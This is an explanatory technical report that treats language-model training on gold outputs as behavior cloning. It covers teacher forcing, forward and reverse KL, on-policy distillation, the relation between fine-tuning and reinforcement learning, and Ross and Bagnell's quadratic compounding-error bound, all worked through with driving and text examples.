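# Imitation learning and maximum-likelihood training on gold outputs

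## Policies, demonstrations and how a text model is trained

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task by copying records of a person or another machine doing it. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. For example, Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that showing a robot how to grasp an object is simple, while designing a numerical reward that produces the same behavior can be hard.

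Much of the training of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, consists of collecting outputs that developers treat as correct (gold outputs) and adjusting the network until it gives those outputs high probability. Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood training, and roboticists call the equivalent procedure behavior cloning. The two fields use different terms for many of the same methods, and these terms are easier to learn with a car as the example.

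### A drive as a sequence of decisions

ALVINN, an early imitation learner, was a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. After about five minutes of training on a human driver's reactions, it could turn a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels into a steering direction (Pomerleau, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*). Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, uses the same idea in a driving simulator, with more sensors and controls.

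The *state* is the situation at one moment, and the *action* is what the driver does in it. Twenty times a second, Kieto's network receives the last quarter-second of camera images, laser scans, speed readings and points marking the lane ahead, and outputs three numbers, for throttle, brake and steering. These inputs are an *observation*, a partial view of the state, because the simulator also contains information that no sensor picks up. "State" and "observation" are interchangeable for most purposes, but the difference matters when the driver being copied has information that the copier lacks.

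A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A driver who always does the same thing in the same situation has a policy that gives a single action probability 1 in each state. A *rollout* (many papers say "trajectory") is the full sequence a policy produces when it acts on its own from some starting state until the task ends. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps in the task. At twenty decisions a second, one minute of driving has a horizon of 1,200.

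The *teacher* is whoever or whatever the training imitates, and the *student* is the model being trained. Much of the literature calls them the "expert" and the "learner". In Kieto's final dataset, the teacher is the simulator's built-in autopilot and the student is a network with about 1.36 million adjustable numbers. "Expert" can be slightly misleading because the theory doesn't require the teacher to be good. Foster and colleagues allow the teacher to be any policy and measure how far the student falls short of it.

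A *demonstration* is a record of the teacher doing the task, written as states and actions in order:

$$(s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$$

Kieto's student learned from 448 demonstrations, each typically 30 seconds long and containing about 600 states with the autopilot's action in every one. A demonstration contains no score, so the student has to do well by a standard it never observes. The record also doesn't show whether the teacher braked out of necessity or habit.

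The *transition* is the rule for how a state and an action lead to the next state. For a car, it depends on physics and whatever else is on the road. States, actions and transitions make up a *Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

### Writing text as a sequence of decisions

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The network takes in the prompt and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Charles" should have a very high probability. The program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. After "Charles", the most probable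 next token should be "Darwin".

This is a Markov decision process with unusually simple parts. The state is the *prefix*, meaning the prompt plus the tokens produced so far. The action is the next token, chosen from 32,000 to 128,000 options according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The transition appends the chosen token to the prefix. In the formulation of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the process stops when the model picks a special end-of-sequence token, so stopping is one of the actions. The language model's next-token probabilities are already a policy, so there is no need to build one on top of the model.

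Generating text differs from driving in two important ways. First, the transition is known and deterministic, since the next prefix is the current prefix plus the new token. Second, the prefix keeps every earlier token. A car that drifts toward the verge and steers back is soon in nearly the same state as a car that never drifted. But a model that writes "Alfred" instead of "Charles" can't delete the word under this process. It can add a correction afterwards, but every later token still depends on a prefix that contains "Alfred".

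A gold output is a demonstration in this process, though it may not look like one. Take the prompt and the answer "Charles Darwin". The first state is the prompt and its action is "Charles"; the second state is the prompt plus "Charles" and its action is "Darwin"; the third action ends the text. Anything already written can serve in this way. Liu, in *Imitation Learning*, a set of course notes, lists text writing next to driving as behavior that leaves usable records without anyone setting out to collect them. (Jurafsky and Martin also use the word "demonstrations" for worked examples placed inside a prompt. Those leave the model's weights unchanged and are a different thing.)

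### The probability of a whole output

There are far too many possible outputs for a model to store a probability for each. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, even three-token outputs number about two thousand trillion. The way around this is to multiply. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $H$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_H$, a policy $\pi$ gives the output the probability

$$\pi(y_1, \ldots, y_H \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{h-1}).$$

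In words, this is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. As Rohatgi, Block and colleagues note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), any distribution over sequences can take this form, so writing one token at a time does not in principle restrict which distributions a model can produce. Any limit comes from the particular network, which may be unable to represent the right next-token probabilities.

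Suppose a student, partway through training, gives "Charles" a probability of 0.5 after the prompt, "Darwin" 0.8 after "Charles", and the end-of-sequence token 0.9 after "Darwin". The whole output has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

*Log loss* is the negative logarithm of that number. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the loss splits into one term per token:

$$-\log \pi(y_1, \ldots, y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{h-1})$$

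With natural logarithms, the three tokens contribute 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, for a total loss of 1.02. Some formulas divide by the number of tokens, which would give 0.34. A student that gave the gold output probability 1 would have a loss of zero. A single gold token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The logarithm is also practical, because a thousand tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which the common 32-bit number format rounds to zero, while their log loss is about 105.

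Training changes the network's weights in small steps to lower this loss over all the recorded outputs. Most of the correction goes to the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the size of the update as proportional to how unlikely the student was to produce the token itself. In the example, the push on each gold token's raw score (the number the network converts into a probability) is one minus the token's current probability, so "Charles" gets a push of 0.5 and the end-of-sequence token only 0.1. If training raises the probability of "Charles" from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves the other gold tokens' probabilities unchanged, the loss falls from 1.02 to 0.55.

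### Comparing two distributions

A gold output supplies one token for each state. A teacher that is itself a language model can supply much more, namely its probability for every token in the vocabulary, and then the natural question is how far apart two distributions are. The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens $v$,

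$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the answer, and so there are two versions:

- *Forward KL*, KL(teacher ‖ student), averages the log ratio of teacher to student probability over the teacher's choices.
- *Reverse KL*, KL(student ‖ teacher), averages the log ratio of student to teacher probability over the student's choices.

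A teacher that accepts the surname alone as an answer to the *Origin of Species* question might start with "Charles" 60% of the time and "Darwin" 40%. If the student splits 90% to 10%, forward KL is 0.31 and reverse KL is 0.23. At 99% to 1%, forward KL rises to 1.18, but reverse KL only reaches 0.46. If the student's probability for "Darwin" fell to zero, forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL would be 0.51. Forward KL gives a large penalty when the student misses something the teacher does, while reverse KL gives a small penalty for that and a large one when the student does things the teacher would not.

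When the teacher picks the token, the student's average log loss equals the teacher's *entropy* (a measure of how spread out the teacher's choices are) plus the forward KL. Song and Zheng (2026) write out this identity in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. For the 90–10 student, that is 0.98 = 0.67 + 0.31. Training the student can't change the teacher's entropy, so lowering log loss on outputs sampled from a teacher means lowering forward KL, even if nobody computes a KL divergence. The entropy term also explains why log loss on real text never reaches zero. Where the teacher could have chosen more than one token, even a perfect copy has an average log loss equal to the teacher's entropy.

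### Recorded sequences and the student's own

The discussion so far has covered what to compare at a given state. Imitation learning also requires choosing which states to train on, and much of the research on imitation is a debate about that choice.

In ordinary training on gold outputs, the prefix always comes from the record. Training scores the student's probability for "Darwin" only after "Charles", even if the student would often have started with "Alfred" (Alfred Russel Wallace also came upon natural selection). In use, there is no record. If the student picks "Alfred", the program appends it, and the next prediction starts from a prefix that may not appear in any gold output. Training lowered the student's loss after "Charles" but gave it no example of what to do after "Alfred". Kieto draws the same contrast for driving. The training objective measures error in states that the autopilot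 visited, whereas the deployed network's own actions determine what its sensors pick up next. Low error on recorded drives is therefore necessary for good driving but not sufficient, since small errors may compound.

Alternatively, the student produces a full rollout, including "Alfred", and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each prefix. Thinking Machines compares the two approaches to ways of learning chess. Watching a grandmaster shows a novice excellent moves, but in positions the novice will rarely reach, while a coach grades the novice's own moves, in positions that do come up. Recorded answers can be reused indefinitely, but the student's own sequences change as it learns, so the student must keep generating new text and the teacher must keep evaluating it throughout training.

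Researchers call training *on-policy* when the current student generates the sequences, and *off-policy* when they come from any other source. Song and Zheng count human reference answers, teacher outputs and the outputs of earlier versions of the same student as off-policy. Text that a student generated last week was on-policy at the time but is off-policy now if the student has been updated since. Having the teacher grade that text again doesn't change which prefixes it covers.

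*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) separates the source of the training sequences from the direction of the KL divergence, though on-policy training often comes with reverse KL and off-policy training with forward KL. A rollout policy ρ generates the sequences, and the training loss averages some measure of disagreement between student and teacher over the prefixes in those sequences. Training is off-policy when ρ is the teacher and on-policy when ρ is the student, whichever measure of disagreement is used. For example, a student can train on its own "Alfred" with forward KL, or on the teacher's "Charles" with reverse KL, if the teacher's full next-token probabilities are available.

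## Maximum likelihood on gold outputs as one kind of imitation

Maximum-likelihood training on gold outputs is behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, applied to writing text one token at a time. A developer's choice is therefore between behavior cloning and other imitation methods, which differ from it in the states the student trains on, the help the teacher gives, what the student matches, or the access that training requires.

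### From log loss to whole outputs

Take a dataset of $n$ prompts with one gold output each, where every pair is an independent draw from the same source. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks, from a set Π of candidate models, the one that gives all the recorded outputs together the highest probability:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(y^i \mid x^i)$$

Taking the negative logarithm doesn't change which model wins. It turns the product into a sum to minimize, with one log-loss term per token:

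$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} -\log \pi(y^i_h \mid x^i, y^i_{<h})$$

Here $y^i_{<h}$ stands for the gold tokens before position $h$. The last line is the summed log loss of ordinary next-token training, and no step involved an approximation. The training program scores tokens one at a time, but in doing so it fits the distribution of whole outputs. (This holds for the sum. Dividing each output's loss by its own length gives the tokens of long outputs less weight, and the result is no longer exactly the maximum-likelihood model.)

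As the dataset grows, the average loss per output approaches its expected value under the source, $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{entropy of } q(\cdot \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

This is the entropy-plus-KL identity applied to whole outputs, so with unlimited data the best model is the one with the smallest forward KL from source to model. If Π contains the source, the best model is the source.

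The KL between whole outputs also splits into one term per position:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<h} \sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<h}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<h}))\big]$$

Each term is an average over prefixes that the source produces. Suppose the source is the earlier teacher, which answers "Charles Darwin" 60% of the time and "Darwin" 40%. A student starts with "Charles" with probability 0.8, "Darwin" with 0.1 and "Alfred" with 0.1. After "Charles", it gives "Darwin" probability 0.8 and then the end-of-sequence token 0.9. After an opening "Darwin", it stops with probability 0.5. The first token contributes 0.38 to the KL, prefixes that begin with "Charles" add 0.20, and the prefix "Darwin" adds 0.28, for a total of 0.86. Whatever the student writes after "Alfred" has weight zero because the source never starts that way, so "Alfred" affects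 the KL only by taking 0.1 of the probability from the other two openings.

### Teacher forcing

Conditioning on the gold prefix at every position is called *teacher forcing*, a term researchers usually credit to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Professor Forcing* (2016) treats it as another name for maximum-likelihood training of sequence models. The two go together because each factor in the likelihood is the probability of a gold token given the gold tokens before it. If the student's own guess replaces one of those earlier tokens, the product is no longer the probability of the gold output. The "teacher" is a fixed gold output that the student can't query.

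Teacher forcing also has practical advantages, which *Towards End-to-end Handwritten Document Recognition* (2022) describes for networks that transcribe handwriting. All the prefixes are available in advance, so a network can train on every position of an output in parallel. Teacher forcing also avoids using the network's own guesses as context early in training, when they are too poor to be useful. To prepare the network for its own mistakes, the paper suggests either putting errors into the prefix while keeping the correct token as the target, or switching to the network's own predictions after the first passes through the data. Both methods depart from maximum likelihood as defined above.

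Teacher forcing can also fail on gold prefixes. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a path-finding puzzle in which several separate paths lead out from a central start point and only one ends at a named goal. The prompt lists the connections, the start and the goal, and the gold output is the correct path. The puzzle is easy to solve by tracing the path backward from the goal, which never requires a choice, and then writing it in reverse.

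Teacher forcing gives the student a shortcut. Once the gold prefix reveals the first point on the correct path, the student can predict each later point by looking up the one connection that leads onward. This lookup fits almost every token without planning. Only the first step requires knowing which path reaches the goal, and the student must learn that from feedback on a single token. In experiments, both the Transformer (the design behind most language models) and the alternative design Mamba failed on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. Hiding the gold prefix and training the model to predict several future tokens at once solved the problem in some settings. Compounding errors can't explain this failure, since the student is already inaccurate in states the teacher visited.

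### The same procedure in a car

To see that all this is behavior cloning, go back to a general task in which the next state may depend on physics, other drivers or chance. Under a policy $\pi$, a demonstration has the probability

$$P(s_1) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h) \prod_{h=1}^{H-1} P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h).$$

In the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, the terms for the starting state and the transitions don't involve the policy. Maximizing the likelihood therefore means minimizing the sum of $-\log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$, which doesn't require knowing the transitions. Foster and colleagues call this procedure log-loss behavior cloning. If the state is the prefix and the action is the next token, this sum is the next-token loss from before, so Rohatgi and colleagues describe next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning.

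Behavior cloning is a slightly wider term than maximum likelihood, because it doesn't require log loss. For a numeric output such as a steering angle, a common choice is squared error. As Liu points out, this is still maximum likelihood, for a policy that spreads its probability in a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted angle. Minimizing the share of steps on which student and teacher disagree is also behavior cloning, but it isn't maximum likelihood.

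*Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025) uses the same formula for actions coarser than a token, such as sentences. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) count most language model training as imitation, including pretraining on large text collections and later supervised fine-tuning on gold outputs for particular tasks.

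Fitting a probability distribution can count as learning to do a task because an imitator never observes the reward. Suppose an unknown grader gives each output a score between 0 and 1. Rohatgi and colleagues, building on Foster and colleagues, use the fact that the furthest the student's average score can fall below the teacher's, over all such graders, equals the *total variation distance* between their output distributions. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of outputs. For the 60–40 teacher and a student that always writes "Charles Darwin", it is 0.4. A grader that accepts both answers scores them equally, but one that accepts only the bare surname gives the teacher 0.4 and the student 0. A student that matches the teacher's distribution scores as well as the teacher under every grader, including many that nobody would ever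 use.

### Four choices

Other imitation learning methods also learn from a teacher but use it differently. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the teacher labels states that the student reached. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations and trains a policy to maximize it. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to tell the student's behavior from the teacher's and rewards the student for fooling it. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token of the student's own text.

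| Method | Whose states | What the teacher supplies | What the student matches | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | The teacher's | One recorded action per state | Single actions | Fixed data |
| DAgger | The student's, pooled with the teacher's | A correction: the action it would take there | Single actions | An environment and a teacher that answers queries |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The student's, compared with the teacher's | Recorded actions | A reward inferred from the demonstrations | Fixed data and usually an environment |
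| Adversarial imitation | The student's, compared with the teacher's | Recorded actions | Frequencies of state–action pairs, or whole trajectories | Fixed data and an environment |
| On-policy distillation | The student's | A distribution over next tokens | Next-token distributions | A teacher model that can score the student's text |

Teachers can also supply values. AggreVaTe's teacher, in a method related to DAgger, estimates how well the task would turn out if the teacher took over after a given action.

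In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) wrote several of these methods in one notation. Behavior cloning minimizes the forward KL between the teacher's and student's actions, averaged over the teacher's states. In its simplest form, DAgger minimizes the same forward KL, averaged over the states that all the policies so far have visited. Adversarial methods compare how often each state-action pair occurs for the teacher and for the student, so a student that often reaches states the teacher rarely visits does badly even if its actions there are sensible.

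Wulfmeier and colleagues make that extra demand explicit with an identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{teacher's pairs} \,\|\, \text{student's pairs}\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{teacher's states} \,\|\, \text{student's states}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher's states}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher's actions} \,\|\, \text{student's actions})\big]$$

The last term is the log loss minus a constant, and the broader match adds the first term. (Their paper labels this divergence "reverse KL", but it averages over the teacher's behavior, which makes it forward KL as this report uses the term.) They also derive a training objective equal to the log loss plus a second term with an adjustable weight. At weight zero it is ordinary maximum likelihood, and at any weight it can run on fixed data, so the rows of the table are less distinct than they appear.

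*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) shows that matching whole trajectories under KL gives exactly the behavior cloning objective, which is the derivation above in reverse. So it is too simple to summarize the table, as people sometimes do, by saying that behavior cloning matches tokens while the other methods match sequences. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would satisfy every row. The methods differ for imperfect students because they penalize different mistakes.

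Methods in the same row can also differ. In adversarial training, for example, a developer can compare prefix–token pairs and give the student a reward at every step, or compare complete responses. PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), gives one reward per response and compares features of the responses instead of the raw text.

The access column means different things for robots and for text. Liu notes that an unfinished policy can cause damage when it acts, which makes interacting with an environment expensive. A language model can explore its environment using only computing time, and the scarce resource is a teacher that can answer queries.

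### Where reinforcement learning begins

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and learns from a score. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives both objectives, and the corresponding updates look much alike:

$$\text{Gold outputs:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data},\, y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

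The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the network's weights. The *advantage* $A$ measures how much better an output scored than a baseline, such as the model's average score on that prompt. The data supply both prompts and outputs in the first line, but only prompts in the second.

Maximum-likelihood training on gold outputs can be rewritten as a case of reinforcement learning, so the formulas alone don't settle where one ends and the other begins. Suppose the student samples its own outputs, and the reward is 1 for reproducing the gold output exactly and 0 for anything else, divided by the student's probability of the gold output. On average, this gives the ordinary maximum-likelihood update. If that probability is 0.01, the weight on a match is 100. *On the Generalization of SFT* attributes the weak generalization of supervised fine-tuning to this kind of implicit reward,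 and proposes multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. That small change improved results on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

A better test is what information the student receives. In imitation learning, the student finds out what the teacher did or would do. In reinforcement learning, it receives a score for its own actions, from a source that need not know how to do the task. The following cases complicate the distinctions between behavior cloning and its relatives and between imitation and reinforcement learning.

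### One-step classification

A network that labels photographs makes one decision per photograph, and its label doesn't affect which photograph comes next, so the teacher and student encounter the same states. DAgger would therefore collect the same kind of data as behavior cloning, and the state term in the identity above is zero, leaving only the log loss. Training a classifier on labeled data is imitation learning with a horizon of 1, though a practitioner learns nothing new from that description.

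Learning from gold outputs still differs from reinforcement learning, because a label identifies the right answer, whereas a reward only indicates whether the student's guess was right. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) finds that its guarantees for learning from right-or-wrong feedback need more examples by a factor of the number of possible labels, because a random guess rarely tests the label that matters.

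Text generation also fits this description if a whole response counts as a single action. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* because the transitions are deterministic and the reward usually comes only at the end. Distribution shift then no longer appears in the mathematics, but a student that writes token by token can still go off course partway through a response.

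### A translation with many valid references

A sentence may have dozens of good translations, but a dataset often records only one. Log loss raises the probability of the recorded translation, and since probabilities sum to 1, others, including good ones, have to lose some. Over many examples, these changes can balance out. If translators choose the formal wording 70% of the time, the student with the lowest expected loss also chooses it 70% of the time. A language model can at least represent that split. In Liu's counterexample, a steering network trained with squared error on a mix of left and right turns learns the average and drives straight ahead.

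Joshi and colleagues question whether it is worth learning how the teacher splits its choices among correct answers, since a user needs only one good answer. Existing guarantees for maximum likelihood assume that the teacher's policy belongs to some manageable set. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a manageable set, and let the teacher choose among correct answers in any way. This allows for far more teachers. With ten valid translations for each of a hundred sentences, one correctness rule is compatible with about 10³⁰¹ teachers, even counting only those that choose evenly among some of the valid translations of each sentence.

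They prove that maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption and give an algorithm that succeeds, using a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of possible correctness rules. The algorithm uses no reward, so it is still imitation, but it isn't designed to match the teacher's distribution.

Even so, a score can contain information that no number of demonstrations would provide. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with three labels, two of which are correct for any input. In one group of worlds, label 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the input. In one other world, the correct labels are always 2 and 3. If the teacher never uses label 1, the student can't tell which kind of world it is in, and the pattern of 2s and 3s may be impossible to predict. But a student that can try label 1 once and find out whether it is correct can answer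 correctly from then on, by always giving 1 if it was correct and always giving 2 if it wasn't.

Even when demonstrations are sufficient, learning from them can take far more examples than learning from other kinds of data. If each question has at most three correct answers, halving the error rate can take about eight times as many demonstrations in the worst case, compared with about twice as many examples if the student sees every correct answer or can submit guesses to a checker. These classes of problem were built to be hard, and human translators have no reason to avoid the most informative wording. Still, they show that a single correct output and a way to check outputs are different kinds of data, and that neither is simply a weaker version of the other.

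### A gold answer without the working

Suppose a dataset contains a mathematics problem and its answer, 42, but not the page of working needed to solve it. Training the student to write "42" straight after the problem is ordinary behavior cloning of a teacher who shows no work. If the student is supposed to write the working first, the dataset contains no example of that working for it to copy.

Maximum likelihood can still be applied by treating the working as an unrecorded variable. Let $p$ be the student's total probability of reaching 42, summed over every possible page of working that ends there. The likelihood objective is to maximize $\log p$. But $p$ is also the student's success rate, which is what reinforcement learning maximizes when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The two updates are closely related:

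$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

Maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning differ only in how much weight they give each problem. Maximum likelihood gives 100 times as much weight as reinforcement learning to a problem that the student solves 1% of the time, and twice as much to one that it solves half the time.

Summing over every possible working is infeasible, so in practice the model samples some. *UFT* (2025) describes a common version, in which the model writes several attempts and the developer fine-tunes it on one that reached the correct answer. Because the gold answer is now used to check the model's own attempts, this is reinforcement learning by the information test, even though the training program minimizes log loss. Full reinforcement learning can use the same check on the final answer, or it can score each step of the working, which takes more work because someone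 has to prepare step-by-step feedback.

### A web corpus with many authors

The derivation only needs a source of text, so it applies to the internet even though no single person has a policy that would produce all of it. Each document can be treated as the result of choosing an author at random and recording what they write. This process gives every text a probability and therefore defines next-token probabilities, so the teacher is a mixture of all the authors. To predict well, the student has to infer from the prefix what kind of author is writing. For example, after a paragraph full of spelling mistakes, it should give further mistakes a higher probability.

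In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to calling this kind of training imitation. One example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its primes. A person who writes "8633, 89, 97" can pick the primes first and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict the next number, and with larger primes this becomes much harder than picking the primes and multiplying them.

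Maximum-likelihood training on gold outputs is behavior cloning, because the student's target is the distribution of the next token given the prefix. Predicting a text can still take more ability than writing it did, because the author knew something that the prefix doesn't contain, like a driver who can see what the car's camera can't. The objective can therefore reward ability beyond human skill. How close training gets to the minimum loss is a separate question.

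Maximum-likelihood training does not score the model's own outputs. A false sentence in the training data contributes to the loss in the same way as a true one, and "gold" means only that the text is the target. Developers who remove low-quality pages give the model better text to imitate.

### A student's own filtered outputs

Several methods, including STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, generate outputs from a model, keep those that pass a check, and train on them with log loss. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as imitating a reweighted distribution, in which each output's weight is its original probability times its reward. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the special case in which every reward is 1 and the outputs come from a fixed source independent of the model.

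The teacher here is a version of the student that only produces outputs that pass the checker. If the student solves a problem 25% of the time, the forward KL from this teacher to the student is $-\log 0.25$, or about 1.39. Without the filter, the student would be imitating itself and its average update would be zero. The training method is behavior cloning, but everything the student can learn from this teacher comes from the checker's pass/fail result, which is a reward.

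At the start of training, if the developer pools all the correct attempts, the average first update points in the same direction as the reinforcement learning update with rewards of 1 and 0. The two updates diverge as the student changes, because the stored attempts stay the same. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. One way to derive such a bound is to write the expected reward as an average over the stored outputs, each weighted by the ratio $r$ of its probability under the current student to its probability under the source, and then apply the inequality $r \geq 1 + \log r$. The two sides are equal when $r = 1$, so the bound is exact for a student that has just generated the data and gets looser as the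 student's probabilities move away from the source's. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to tighten the bound, and a model trained with their method scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students.

Filtering also discards the failures. *SRFT* (2025) points out that with rewards of +1 and −1, the reinforcement learning objective has two parts. The first raises the probability of correct answers and has the same form as fine-tuning on gold outputs, except that the current student wrote the answers. The second lowers the probability of wrong answers, and training only on the student's successes omits it. This omission does make training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains that the objective has an upper bound without negative examples, whereas lowering the probability of stored failures can continue without limit and ruin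 the model.

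## The argument that small errors compound

The person who taught ALVINN to steer kept the van in the middle of the road, so the training data contained no views from a van that had drifted toward the edge and no examples of steering back. A network that drives by itself will sometimes drift, and Pomerleau realized that ALVINN therefore needed examples of recovering, which a competent driver doesn't provide.

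The first version of ALVINN (Pomerleau, 1988) learned from simulated road images instead. The images took hours of computing to generate, and a network trained on gentle simulated curves performed poorly on sharp real ones. Learning from a human driver on real roads solved both problems but introduced the new one.

Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 0.25 meters, seven to the left and seven to the right, moving nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective correct. Each recorded image produced 14 others, showing the road from up to 1.75 meters to either side of the van's real position. The software also adjusted the driver's steering direction to match each shifted image. After this training, ALVINN drove up to half a mile at a time on roads that included a dirt track and a two-lane highway. Pomerleau reports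 no run without the shifted images, so it is unclear how much they helped.

The method relies on simple geometry, which gives both the view from a displaced van and the right response to it. Text has no similar formula for choosing the best next token, for example after a model has started its answer with "Alfred".

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage such errors can do. Suppose each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the step is a complete loss. The argument has four parts:

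1. In the states the teacher visits, the student picks a different action from the teacher with average probability ε per step.
2. A wrong action can lead to states that the teacher never visited, where the student's training gives no guarantee about what it will do.
3. Every step in those states can cost the maximum of 1.
4. The student may never get back.

A developer can measure ε on recorded demonstrations. The bound allows for the worst that could follow a mistake, where the learner enters unfamiliar states, incurs the maximum cost and never recovers, but it holds whether or not this happens.

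Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides, proves the bound by asking at each step whether the student has already made a mistake. Take a teacher that always does the same thing in the same state, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the student's error rate at step $t$ in the teacher's states. Until its first mistake, the student has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in a state the teacher could have reached. The probability of at least one mistake by step $t$ is therefore no more than $\varepsilon_1 + \cdots + \varepsilon_t$. Without a mistake, the step costs the student what it would cost the teacher. With one, it costs at most 1 more. Adding up the steps gives

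$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon_i \;\leq\; H \sum_{i=1}^{H} \varepsilon_i \;=\; \varepsilon H^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can ruin.

Some tasks reach this bound exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. Sokolov's example has three states, which can be pictured as a fork and two roads. The teacher always takes the left road and then drives straight on. The correct action on the right road is to turn, but the teacher never goes there, so no demonstration shows the turn. Suppose a student takes the right road with probability εH and otherwise copies the teacher. Its average error rate on the teacher's states is only ε, because it errs only at the fork, which is one step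 out of H. But when it takes the right road, it drives straight on and loses the entire task. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the student takes the right road 10% of the time and loses all 100 steps when it does, so its average loss is 10, which equals εH².

If the errors are spread evenly over the task, the loss is about half as large, because a typical first mistake comes partway through. The table shows the expected number of lost steps for a student with a constant error rate of 0.001. In the middle column, the student has a 10% chance of recovering at each step after a mistake, so it spends ten steps off course on average.

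| Steps in the task (H) | No recovery | Recovery after ten steps on average | Immediate recovery | Worst case, εH² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,200 | 502 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 1,440 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the loss if the student can't recover, and roughly doubles it if it can. At 1,200 steps, or one minute of driving, the worst-case figure is larger than the number of steps, so it is no longer useful to a developer. The student in the table loses 502 steps if it can't recover and about 12 if it can. Its error rate on the teacher's states is the same in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish them by testing on recorded demonstrations.

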